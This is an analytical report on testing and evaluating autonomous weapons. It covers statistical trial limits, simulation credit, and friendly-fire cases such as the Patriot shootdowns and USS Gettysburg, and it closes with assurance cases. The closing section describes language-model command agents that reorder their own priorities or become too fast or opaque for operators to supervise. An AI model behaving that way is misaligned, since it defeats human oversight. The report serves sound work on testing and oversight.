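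The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing warns that test results "provide only a snapshot" of the performance of a weapon that keeps learning after troops receive it. Such a weapon can lose what it learned in training about rare but important situations because it seldom encounters them. Repeating old tests would catch some of these losses, and monitoring the weapon in the field might catch others.

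The guidebook also describes growth curves, which plot failures over time and project when the weapon will be good enough. These curves use results from several versions, not just the last. However, most of the underlying models ignore changes in the environment. If failures fall steadily over a year of desert trials, that may be partly because engineers tuned the software to that desert.

### More combinations than trials

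Each limit so far applies to a single combination of conditions. Ten conditions with two settings each, such as day or night and clear or foggy, make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Running 299 trials of each would take 306,176 trials. For real autonomous systems, the Department of Defense guidebook puts the number of possible conditions and scenarios in the range of "billions to trillions". Thirty two-valued conditions make more than a billion combinations, and 40 make more than a trillion.

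Combinatorial testing can cover every triple of settings, not just every pair, in few trials. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a tutorial from the US standards agency NIST, presents 13 tests that cover all triples for ten two-valued factors. There are 960 such triples, for example "night, fog, low altitude", but each test covers 120 of them, so 13 carefully chosen tests can cover them all.

The method depends on most faults needing only a few conditions to trigger them. NIST examined failures in several kinds of software and found good support for this. In a NASA database application, a single condition triggered 67 per cent of failures, two or fewer triggered 93 per cent, and three or fewer triggered 98 per cent. No failure in any of the programs studied needed more than six conditions.

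Those programs were conventional software, including a web browser, a server and medical devices. An image recogniser may be different, because its output can depend on thousands of pixels that do not correspond to any factor on the testers' list. Testers have to reduce continuous quantities such as visibility to a few values, so they may miss a fault that appears only at values in between. They also need to know the correct response in every test, which is easy when the only object is a parked bus but harder when the weapon must decide whether to break off an attack.

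Another problem is that the 13 tests include each triple fewer than two times on average. That is enough to find a coding error that occurs every time, but if fog, darkness and low altitude together make a drone fail 20 per cent of the time, a single test under those conditions has an 80 per cent chance of missing the failure. Combinatorial testing can show that testers have tried a combination, but it does not give a useful limit on how often the weapon fails under that combination.

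Testers can't always arrange the conditions they want, especially the weather. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* therefore describes how to calculate the share of combinations that an existing set of tests covers. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing suggests a related check, comparing the interactions in the test data with those in the operational environment.

A test program can have a high coverage score and still miss an obvious condition. Ten two-valued factors give 180 pairs of settings, and only 18 of them involve night, so a program with no night flights could report 90 per cent coverage of pairs. A list of the missing pairs would be more useful to a commander than the percentage.

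### What a simulated attack is worth

Since live trials are scarce, testers would like to count simulated ones towards the total. Bayesian statistics provides a way to do this. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it as results arrive.

Suppose testers begin by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After n live trials without a failure, the probability that the rate is below 1 per cent is 1 − 0.99^(n+1). This probability reaches 95 per cent after 298 trials, nearly the same number as before. Now suppose the testers also have 1,000 simulated attacks without a failure and count each one as a fraction of a live trial.

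| Value of one simulated attack, in live trials | Credit for 1,000 simulated attacks | Clean live trials still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 298 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 248 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 198 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 98 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 0 |

The rows differ only in how much the testers trust the simulation, and at 0.3 they could approve the weapon without firing it. Running more simulations would make this worse. With a million clean simulated attacks, counting each one as 0.0003 of a live trial would be enough to eliminate live trials. Dong, He and colleagues (2015) found in *Bayesian Sample Size Optimization Method for Integrated Test Design* that a standard way of weighting simulated missile tests breaks down for this reason when there are very many simulated samples. One remedy is to cap the total credit, for instance at 100 live trials regardless of the number of runs, because extra runs do not correct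 mistakes in the simulator.

Testers can also measure how far to trust a simulator by running the same trials in simulation and in reality. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues did this in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), using a robot arm that picked up objects such as toy food. They matched 60 real trials with simulated copies, used the average difference to correct the simulator's results, and then added hundreds more simulated trials.

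The benefit depended on how well the simulator predicted individual results. With correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 between real and simulated scores, the method saved roughly 20 to 25 per cent of the real trials. In a third case, the correlation was about −0.05 and the method saved none. The simulator correctly treated the objects' starting positions as easy, but it could not predict the smaller differences in the real arm's performance. Adding simulations eventually stopped helping because the 60 real trials limited how precisely the researchers could correct the simulator.

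A saving of a quarter is useful, but it is much smaller than those in the table's lower rows. Badithela and colleagues were also estimating average performance, which is easier than assessing a rare failure, and even with 700 extra simulations their range for the arm's score was about 16 percentage points wide. If a drone attacks a bus once in 1,000 trials, 60 matched trials will probably contain no such attack, so testers will have nothing to check the simulator's version against.

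### Choosing the prior

When no failures occur, the number of trials needed also depends on the prior, the starting assumption about how likely each failure rate is. A prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely requires 298 clean trials. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" choice, puts more weight on very low and very high rates and requires about 190. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that uninformative priors can give conflicting advice when no failures have been observed. They prefer that analysts state what they actually know, since deliberately cautious figures can lead to poor decisions later.

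Officials may not know enough to specify a full prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, a method for such cases. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Of all the priors that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

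Even so, prior confidence can greatly reduce testing. In an example from *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), it cut the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a fatal accident from 275 million miles to 69 million. But when the calculation assumed 43 fatalities, the same method required 10 to 20 times more miles than the alternatives. An official who relies on prior confidence to shorten a test will therefore probably have to extend it substantially if failures appear.

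DOT&E's *STAT Bayesian Guidance 3.0* asks analysts to judge how relevant earlier information is, let operational results change the answer, and check how much the conclusion depends on the prior. For the simulated attacks above, that check would mean publishing the whole table instead of only the row the program office prefers.

### What test statisticians can do with a small budget

Few weapons will ever get 2,995 live trials, and test statisticians do not usually ask for that many. They try to find the conditions in which a weapon performs badly and to learn as much as possible from each trial. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation, cites a test of submarine sonar as an example of getting the most from very limited data collected in a few conditions.

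Designed experiments need fewer trials because they change several conditions at once. Suppose testers want to know how light, fog, distance and cover affect a drone, and each condition has two settings. If they start from one baseline and change one condition at a time, they have five set-ups, and flying each one eight times takes 40 trials. If they instead fly each of the 16 possible combinations once, they still get eight trials at each setting of every condition. Those 16 trials can also show whether fog matters more at long range.

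Eight well-chosen trials could still separate the effects of the four individual conditions, but only if interactions among three or more conditions are small. They would not separate the combined effects of some pairs of conditions from those of others. For example, a problem caused by fog and distance together might look the same as one caused by light and cover.

Sixteen trials without a wrong attack still leave an upper limit of 17 per cent on the rate of wrong attacks, at 95 per cent confidence. Testers learn more if they measure how close the drone came to a mistake. For example, a drone might attack anything with a match score above 0.9. If it gives a bus 0.3 in clear air but 0.85 in fog, testers have found a danger without waiting for a wrong attack. When they can record only hits and misses, they can use logistic regression to estimate how conditions change the chance of success.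 IDA combined this method with a designed experiment to study helicopter missile targeting.

Statisticians also borrow data from related systems and earlier tests. IDA (2013) did this for the Stryker family of armoured vehicles, using a model that estimated from the data how much weight to give each vehicle type and test stage. This is better than having a program office choose the weights, but vehicles that share most of their parts are a favourable case, and a new targeting algorithm may have no closely related system to borrow data from.

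In sequential testing, testers use the results so far to decide what to do next. A drone that fails 5 per cent of the time will, on average, have its first failure after about 20 trials, so testers who planned 299 trials without a failure can usually stop early and send it back for repair. They have to set the stopping rules beforehand. If they restart the count after every failure without fixing anything, a drone with a 1 per cent failure rate will eventually produce 299 successes in a row, and it has a better than even chance of doing so within 14 attempts at the run.

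Testers with 100 live trials could use 16 for a designed experiment and find that the drone comes closest to attacking a bus in fog. They could then run 59 more in fog, under conditions as varied as they can arrange. If all 59 succeed, the failure rate in fog is probably below 5 per cent, and it should be lower in the other conditions if fog is the worst. The remaining 25 trials could go to a red team free to look for conditions worse than fog.

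## Accidents in combat and exercises

After an accident, investigators can check whether the fault had appeared in earlier tests. Two shootdowns by American Patriot missile batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which killed three aircrew, involved both faults already described in test reports and faults nobody had seen before.

### How a Patriot battery fires

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system with a radar, launchers and a control van. Its software classifies each object on the radar, for example as an aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (which homes in on radars). In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in DoD's terms.

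Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley is an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. Patriot operates much lower than Safeguard did, where it is far easier to confuse one object with another, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for manual control, and crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was very pleased with the system, and it then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that this would lead to trouble, but says he "got nowhere".

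### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence and killed the pilot and navigator.

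The RAF's board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings, which include eight contributory factors. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted IFF mode, but nobody had loaded the codes. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the air traffic. The board also criticised the rules of engagement, crew training, aircraft routing and the instructions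 to aircrew about flying without IFF.

One of the eight factors is "autonomous Patriot battery operation", but "autonomous" here means that the battery had no direct link to its headquarters. The software assigned the wrong label, and the crew launched the missile.

US Central Command's investigation placed more emphasis on the British transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules. Both investigations could be right about the transponder, but acting on the American emphasis would mean repairing aircraft, while acting on the British list would also mean changing Patriot.

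The sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The RAF board estimated about a minute and thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than ten seconds. They may be counting from different moments. Better training might have saved the Tornado if the crew had a minute, but if they had only ten seconds, the Army would have done better to change the software or the rules for firing.

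### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check the target before firing, but the software stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Standby was the only thing stopping the system from firing automatically, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for a ballistic missile, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

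The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died while returning from a mission. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home, he had described avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings. According to the public summary, two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and soldiers had violated launch procedures. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* notes that the summary did not explain why. The summary differs from Hawley's account, and the difference affects how to test for the fault. If the software mistook a jet for a missile, testers could look for the fault by flying jets past a battery. If the software registered a missile where there was nothing, they would have to reproduce the interference, probably with several radars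 running close together.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who in its view had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

### What the Army already knew

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged all nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles to be successes or probable successes. In an unclassified summary, the board (2005) blamed the shootdowns on three shortfalls: unreliable IFF, poor sharing of information among air-defence systems, and largely automatic operation that did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also conceded that it often had too little data to establish exact causes.

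The board wrote that the poor IFF performance was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown it. The board was "puzzled" that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly.

Hawley's review of old test reports found that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot sometimes put objects in the wrong category. Later software updates did not fully correct this, and the warnings did not reach the people who trained crews. The Army assumed that operators would catch the mistakes but never tested whether they could. According to the official inquiries Hawley read, the Army had a culture of "trusting the system without question". An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers had become less skilled at keeping track of aircraft because their training had focused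 on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

| Fault | Known before the war? | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Software put objects in the wrong category | Yes, from operational tests | Tests had already exposed it |
| Encrypted IFF often failed | Yes, from training exercises | Exercises had already exposed it |
| Crews did not catch the software's mistakes | Hawley had warned of it | Planted errors in a virtual simulator |
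| The Tornado's transponder could fail without a warning | Apparently not | Bench tests that cut its power |
| Interference could create a false missile | Unclear | A live trial with several radars |
| "Ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode | Only as a risk of a procedure at most ten days old | Talking through the effect of each command |

Finding the last fault required no equipment. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which experts ask what each command would do at the wrong time, is designed for such problems. An afternoon's tabletop exercise might have been enough to reveal the fault, if a participant had known how the automatic mode worked.

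Live trials with ordinary air traffic would probably not have helped much. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. By the rule of three, testers would need about 61,000 sorties without a shootdown to rule out a rate that high. But they could have looked for the Tornado's problem by having an aircraft with its transponder off descend towards a battery a few times.

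Hawley prefers another figure, the 18 per cent of engagements that were wrong (2 of 11). That figure is correct, but it depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and the same two mistakes had occurred, it would have been about 2 per cent, and friendly pilots would have been no safer.

### Why known faults stayed

On this evidence, the Army's main failure was that it did not act on what it knew. Hawley's 1992 warning makes the case look slightly clearer than it is, because the paper was unpublished and his own review found that the Army's human-factors specialists had never discussed crews' ability to supervise the automation in their formal assessments of Patriot. A complex weapon also accumulates a long list of known faults over 20 years, and the important ones are easier to pick out after an accident.

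Hindsight can't explain Patriot's later test failures, because the Army already knew about many of the problems. The U.S. Army said in December 2004 that it had already improved Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. In 2006 it tested a software upgrade meant to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". His team was pressed hard to support releasing the upgrade on a promise that it would be repaired later. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

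Part of the explanation is administrative. When a test finds a fault in hardware or software, the program manager must produce a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator follows its progress. When the fault is in training, the evaluator can inform the commands responsible but cannot require them to respond. Officials had often dismissed problems with Patriot's operators as training issues, and Hawley found that the Army had never dealt with most of these problems.

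Poor training also spoiled the 2006 test. The crews had completed their courses without reaching the required standard, so testers could not tell whether a bad result came from the new software or from the crews. The testers rewrote some events to suit them, which made the test easier and less informative.

### Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system can engage targets automatically, but that day the captain decided to fire.

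The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. The system's recordings showed an airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a descending fighter. One had picked up a military code that probably came from another aircraft. The West Point study of automation bias goes a little too far in saying that the system had identified the aircraft as civilian, because Aegis supplied data that suggested this but people classified it.

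The investigators mainly blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. Critics put more blame on the design, because the large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work it out from changing numbers. Missile shots at target drones would not have revealed either problem. Putting a tired crew in a virtual simulator with a surface battle and an ambiguous airliner could have revealed them. The Navy later funded this kind of research in a program on decision-making under stress.

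Although specialists discussed the Vincennes widely, Hawley found no mention of it in the human-factors documents on Patriot.

### Phalanx and Lohatla

In February 1991, an Iraqi missile was heading for the battleship USS Missouri, which fired chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The nearby frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic target-acquisition mode. The gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri. According to DoD, nobody was hurt, though other accounts mention a minor injury. Testing Phalanx on one ship could not have revealed this interaction, but a simulation of two ships could have if its designers had included chaff and the paths of stray rounds.

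The Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft with its Phalanx gun during an exercise in the Pacific in June 1996. The aircraft was towing a target for gunnery practice, and both crew members ejected safely. According to many accounts, the gun locked on to the aircraft instead of the target. Investigators blamed an officer who ordered firing before the aircraft was out of the gun's range. Both explanations may be true. A rehearsal with a simulated aircraft would have been an inexpensive way to check the timing.

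In October 2007 a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung out of control during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen. The official inquiry blamed a small pin that had sheared. A radar and computer can aim the gun, and the press at first speculated about a software fault, but the crew was reportedly operating it manually. If these accounts are right, the accident reveals little about autonomous targeting, although lists of "killer robot" incidents still include it. Inspections and endurance tests would have been the best way to find a weak pin.

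### USS Gettysburg and the cases since

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The Houthis, the Yemeni group the aircraft had been sent against, had just attacked the ships with drones and missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles.

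The Navy's inquiry, released in December 2025, described weeks of trouble with IFF and with the data link that shares aircraft positions. The sailors on duty did not know IFF was failing, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and a Navy official said related software problems turned up "across the board", not only on cruisers. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser's sailors on watch thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. After the first report of a mistake, the officer in charge of the watch took almost five minutes to order a halt.

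But the inquiry held that the captain was wrong to fire and that crews across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). It did not blame automation. The press release, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions training, teamwork and cohesion but not software. Since the Navy has spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis faults since the incident, the press release leaves out an important part of what happened.

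Testers had been aboard the Gettysburg in August and September 2023 for exercises that included tracking crewed aircraft. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* said that year that there was too little data to judge whether this generation of Aegis was effective, and DOT&E repeated this a year later. In March 2025, three months after the shootdown, another cruiser tracked targets while sharing radar data with a destroyer, and the exercise "revealed performance issues" in both Aegis and the sharing network. DOT&E does not say whether the Gettysburg had the same faults. Still, a similar exercise before the deployment, with friendly jets returning and IFF switched off, would have been a good way to look for them. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with its carrier group, so its crew had little chance to find such problems themselves.

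On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft shot down a US Air Force F-16 near Iran. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Central Command attributed this to "incorrect targeting" and did not mention automation. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) counts four American fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in that war. No official inquiry published in 2025 or 2026 is known to have attributed a wrong engagement to automation. This is weak evidence that automation caused none, because inquiries are slow and the Navy redacted many of the Gettysburg inquiry's conclusions.

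Claims from other battlefields are harder to use as evidence. In 2021 a United Nations panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone, and it published no logs from the weapon, but many news reports treated this as the first autonomous killing. Even if those reports are right, they describe an attack on enemy fighters, which is not a failure of the weapon.

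### Should defensive weapons be exempt?

Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx could all qualify for Directive 3000.09's exemption for supervised defensive weapons. Exempt weapons skip the senior review but must still be tested.

The case for the exemption is that people are too slow for some attacks. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles, because operators who insisted on checking each one could be overwhelmed. Holding back a defensive weapon can also lead to deaths. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley says this took Patriot "out of the fight", and the troops it protected were lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

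Most of the accidents described here involved defensive weapons of this exempt kind. This does not show that defensive weapons are more dangerous, because armed forces have used them for decades and have far less experience with other autonomous weapons. A senior review might not have prevented the loss of the Tornado. The officials would have seen that Patriot had tests and a training course, and the review has no set threshold for passing. At best, they might have asked who was responsible for correcting the faults that the tests had found.

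A stronger objection is that the exemption depends on a weapon's purpose, regardless of what else is in the sky. The Department of Defense extends it to networked defence, in which the weapon may be some distance from the base it protects. Orders and radar tracks then have to pass between several posts, as they did before the F/A-18 shootdown. Patriot's automatic mode made sense against a massed missile attack, but crews in Iraq used it where there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile.

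## Combining the evidence into a case for fielding

The US Army relied on Patriot crews to catch the software's mistakes without testing whether they could. An assurance case is a method for exposing gaps like this. Its claim states what must be true of a weapon, for example that the operators stop most mistaken attacks. Its evidence is what people have observed about the weapon, and its argument explains why test results should also hold in use.

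The argument linking the evidence to the claims is the easiest part of the case to neglect. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that claims and evidence without a sound argument create only the appearance of assurance. For example, a thousand successful flights over desert don't support a claim about flights over farmland unless someone can explain why the difference in terrain doesn't matter.

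Engineers already use assurance cases in aerospace, railways, car manufacturing and healthcare, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). They break a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test, though a well-organized case can still omit the most important claim. The Department of Defense recommends listing "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be wrong, and answering each one. The department concedes that overall confidence in a finished case is difficult to judge.

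### The guidebook's sequence

In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense says that no single method can produce enough evidence about an autonomous system. Methods that cover many situations rely on simplifying assumptions, while the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to cover as many. The department therefore recommends alternating between the two.

Engineers begin with a model of what the software should do, then run the software through very large numbers of simulated scenarios. They also search the code for inputs that cause unacceptable decisions, and prove what they can mathematically. Next they run the software on the type of computer the weapon uses, to check that it decides fast enough, and add operators in simulators. The real weapon then goes through tests against simulated threats, fully live tests on a closed range, and finally operational tests with ordinary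 users.

Engineers also test more of the weapon as they go. They might start with a camera and its recognition software, add the other sensors, and only later test the whole aircraft or a group of aircraft. At each stage they use the cheap tests to choose conditions for the expensive ones, skipping any in which the weapon is certain to succeed or fail.

A table in the guidebook matches 29 methods to 15 problems. Adversarial testing, for example, is marked as helping with five, including exploitable vulnerabilities and components whose workings testers can't inspect. The table is a useful checklist, but a mark doesn't indicate how much a method helps, or whether the method can show how often a failure happens or only that it can happen. Marks are also given too freely. The overall process is marked as helping with all 15 problems, although the accompanying text explains how it helps with only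 six.

The sequence of methods does not include tabletop wargames. This is a gap, because a weapon's safety depends partly on where commanders decide to use it.

### A loitering munition

Suppose an army wants a loitering munition, a weapon that circles and then dives at its target like the Harpy, to attack armoured vehicles. The crew draws an area on a map, and the munition searches it for up to 30 minutes. It can attack without permission, but the operator sees an image of the chosen target and can call off the dive while the radio link works. Under DoD's rules, this weapon would need a senior review.

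*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers AI in physical machines generally, recommends that the main claim name the software version, the task, the operating conditions, who has authority over the system and how much risk is acceptable. For the munition, the claim might read: "When a trained crew launches version 4 by day over open country, with an operator supervising, it will attack something other than an armoured vehicle on no more than 1 flight in 100." The army has to choose the limit of 1 in 100, since Directive 3000.09 contains no such figure.

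This claim depends on several narrower ones:

- The munition stays within its area and time limit.
- Its software rarely chooses a wrong target.
- An enemy cannot easily trick it into choosing one.
- Operators stop most of its mistaken attacks.
- Commanders launch it only in the stated conditions.

The army then collects evidence by five methods, with these invented results:

| Method | Result | Claim it bears on | What it leaves unsupported |
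|---|---|---|---|
| Wargame | Five of eight teams, when losing ground, launch it over the edge of a town | Commanders keep to the stated conditions | Any claim about how the munition performs |
| Red team | A metal frame on a lorry attracts an attack. Engineers retrain the software, and a second team finds no new trick in two weeks | An enemy cannot easily trick it | Resistance to tricks that nobody tried |
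| Simulation | The retrained software chooses a wrong target on 50 of 10,000 flights | The software rarely chooses a wrong target | Performance on real images |
| Operator study | Operators stop 70 of 100 planted mistakes | Operators stop most mistaken attacks | Performance when operators are tired or the link fails |
| Live flights | It stays within its limits on all 20 flights but starts to dive on a lorry on 3 | It stays within its limits, and the software rarely chooses a wrong target | A failure rate as low as 1 in 100 |

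The wargame is evidence against a claim. The army could respond by testing the munition at the edges of towns and widening the stated conditions if it performs well, or by making the planning software reject any area that overlaps a built-up zone. Telling commanders in the manual to avoid towns would be a weaker response, because the players had presumably also read their instructions.

Twenty flights without a breach of the munition's limits rule out only a breach rate above about 14 per cent. But a boundary check is a short piece of code that engineers can analyse mathematically. The Department of Defense calls a monitor that can block unsafe actions during a mission "runtime assurance", and accepts weaker evidence about the rest of the software when a validated monitor is on board. That is reasonable for the boundary, provided the munition has its correct position. If an enemy spoofs its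 satellite navigation, the monitor may approve an attack several kilometres outside the area. If the monitor relies on the same camera and recogniser that mistook a lorry for a target, it also offers little protection against that error.

Leaving aside the live flights, the results look reassuring. If the software chooses a wrong target on 0.5 per cent of flights and operators stop 70 per cent of these attacks, wrong attacks occur on 0.15 per cent of flights. If the link also fails on a quarter of flights, the figure rises to 0.5 × (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25), or 0.24 per cent.

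Even that figure may be too low. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence and common causes of failure. The mistakes planted in the operator study may have included many that were easy to spot, such as obvious buses, whereas the software's own mistakes are more likely to be lorries that a person would also mistake for armoured carriers. If operators stop only 30 per cent of those, wrong attacks occur on 0.39 per cent of flights. The army could check by repeating the study with images that the software got wrong.

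### When the simulation and the live trial disagree

All these estimates rely on the simulated rate of 0.5 per cent. If that rate were right, the chance of three or more wrong choices in 20 live flights would be about 1 in 7,500, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the live results.

Adding the results together would be the worst way to combine them. Fifty wrong choices in 10,000 simulated flights and 3 in 20 live flights would become 53 in 10,020, or 0.53 per cent. The live trial would then barely affect the estimate, although it is the only evidence from real lorries.

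The Department of Defense advises that such a conflict usually means a flaw in the models or assumptions behind the simulation. Engineers should find and fix the flaw, then rerun the large batch of tests. But the fault may also lie with the range, so before changing the simulator, they should check that the munitions carried version 4, that visibility was within the stated conditions, and that the vehicles were where the range's records put them.

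They can then feed the recorded camera images from the three flights back into the software on a bench. If it chooses the lorries again, the problem is probably in the images or the recogniser. If it does not, they should check the munition's computer, timing and wiring. They should also inspect the optics. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes a virtual lens, camera and recogniser in which changes such as damaged pixels, a dimmer image or a different resolution affected how well the system detected objects. The model was not calibrated against a real detector, but it illustrates how worn or replaced parts can cause what looks like a software failure.

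Suppose the software does choose the lorries again. The engineers recreate the same scenes in the simulator, but there the software ignores the lorries. They compare the two sets of images and find that the lorries on the range had hot engines because they had just driven into position, whereas every parked lorry in the simulator was cold. After they correct this, the simulator predicts that the software will choose wrongly on 13 per cent of flights over recently driven lorries.

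The engineers then need fresh data to validate the corrected simulator. Another 15 live flights would produce only about two wrong choices, too few for a good check. Instead, the engineers could mount the camera and software on a reusable drone, fly it past hundreds of hot and cold lorries, and compare the software's match scores with the simulator's predictions. The Department of Defense recommends such stand-in aircraft, which it calls surrogate platforms, though they wouldn't reproduce the munition's dive.

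If the new prediction holds, the main claim is false as written. The army can retrain the recogniser and repeat the tests of target choice, or it can narrow the claim. A claim limited to areas without recently driven lorries might be true but would be useless, because no commander could know whether an area qualified. Limiting the claim to desert that surveillance aircraft have watched for a day would give commanders a condition they could check more easily.

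The reverse conflict, with good live results and poor simulated ones, needs the same investigation. Twenty successful live flights in sunshine would not outweigh a simulated failure in fog.

### When only narrow claims hold

Richard and colleagues studied a different kind of military AI, agents that pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and may delegate work to other agents. These agents are usually built on language models. In June 2026, DoD launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. DoD promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues examined whether existing methods could support such a promise.

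They screened 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. From these they identified eight assumptions that testers make about a system, and concluded that agents weaken all eight. Most of the assumptions are safer for a munition with fixed software:

| Assumption | How an agent in a command system weakens it | Loitering munition with fixed software |
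|---|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each | It invents new actions as it works | Largely holds for flight, less so for recognising images |
| Testers can specify the inputs | It chooses which sources to consult | The sensors are fixed, but an enemy can alter the scene |
| The connected systems stay fixed | It may gain tools or other agents after approval | Holds unless it takes targets from a network |
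| Repeated trials sample one stable process | Small differences build up over many steps | Largely holds within one version |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while its version number does not | Fails if the enemy or terrain changes |
| The objective stays fixed | It may reorder its priorities | Holds |
| Tests of parts predict the whole | Agents interpret each other's free-form messages | Doubtful if several munitions share targets |
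| An operator can supervise | It may be too fast or opaque to follow | Doubtful with many munitions or a poor link |

One of their invented scenarios shows why sampling is difficult. An agent that assigns military units proposes moving a maintenance unit, and also moving the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force attacks. A tester might put both in the class "reassign a unit" and check only one, although the second could be disastrous.

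Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how such systems behave, but that testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature. For example, testers could define a limited mission, check an agent's steps as well as its final answer, block forbidden actions automatically, and measure how much results vary between identical runs. Richard and colleagues derived ten of these narrower claims, but none covers whether an operator can supervise the system, because they left out the studies of people that such a claim requires.

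The study is a careful argument from documents, supplemented by about a dozen interviews, not an experiment. The researchers acknowledge that secret programs may have better methods and that many of the remedies they discuss are untested in command systems. They also exclude rule-based systems and classical machine learning, so their conclusions do not cover a munition with an ordinary image recogniser.

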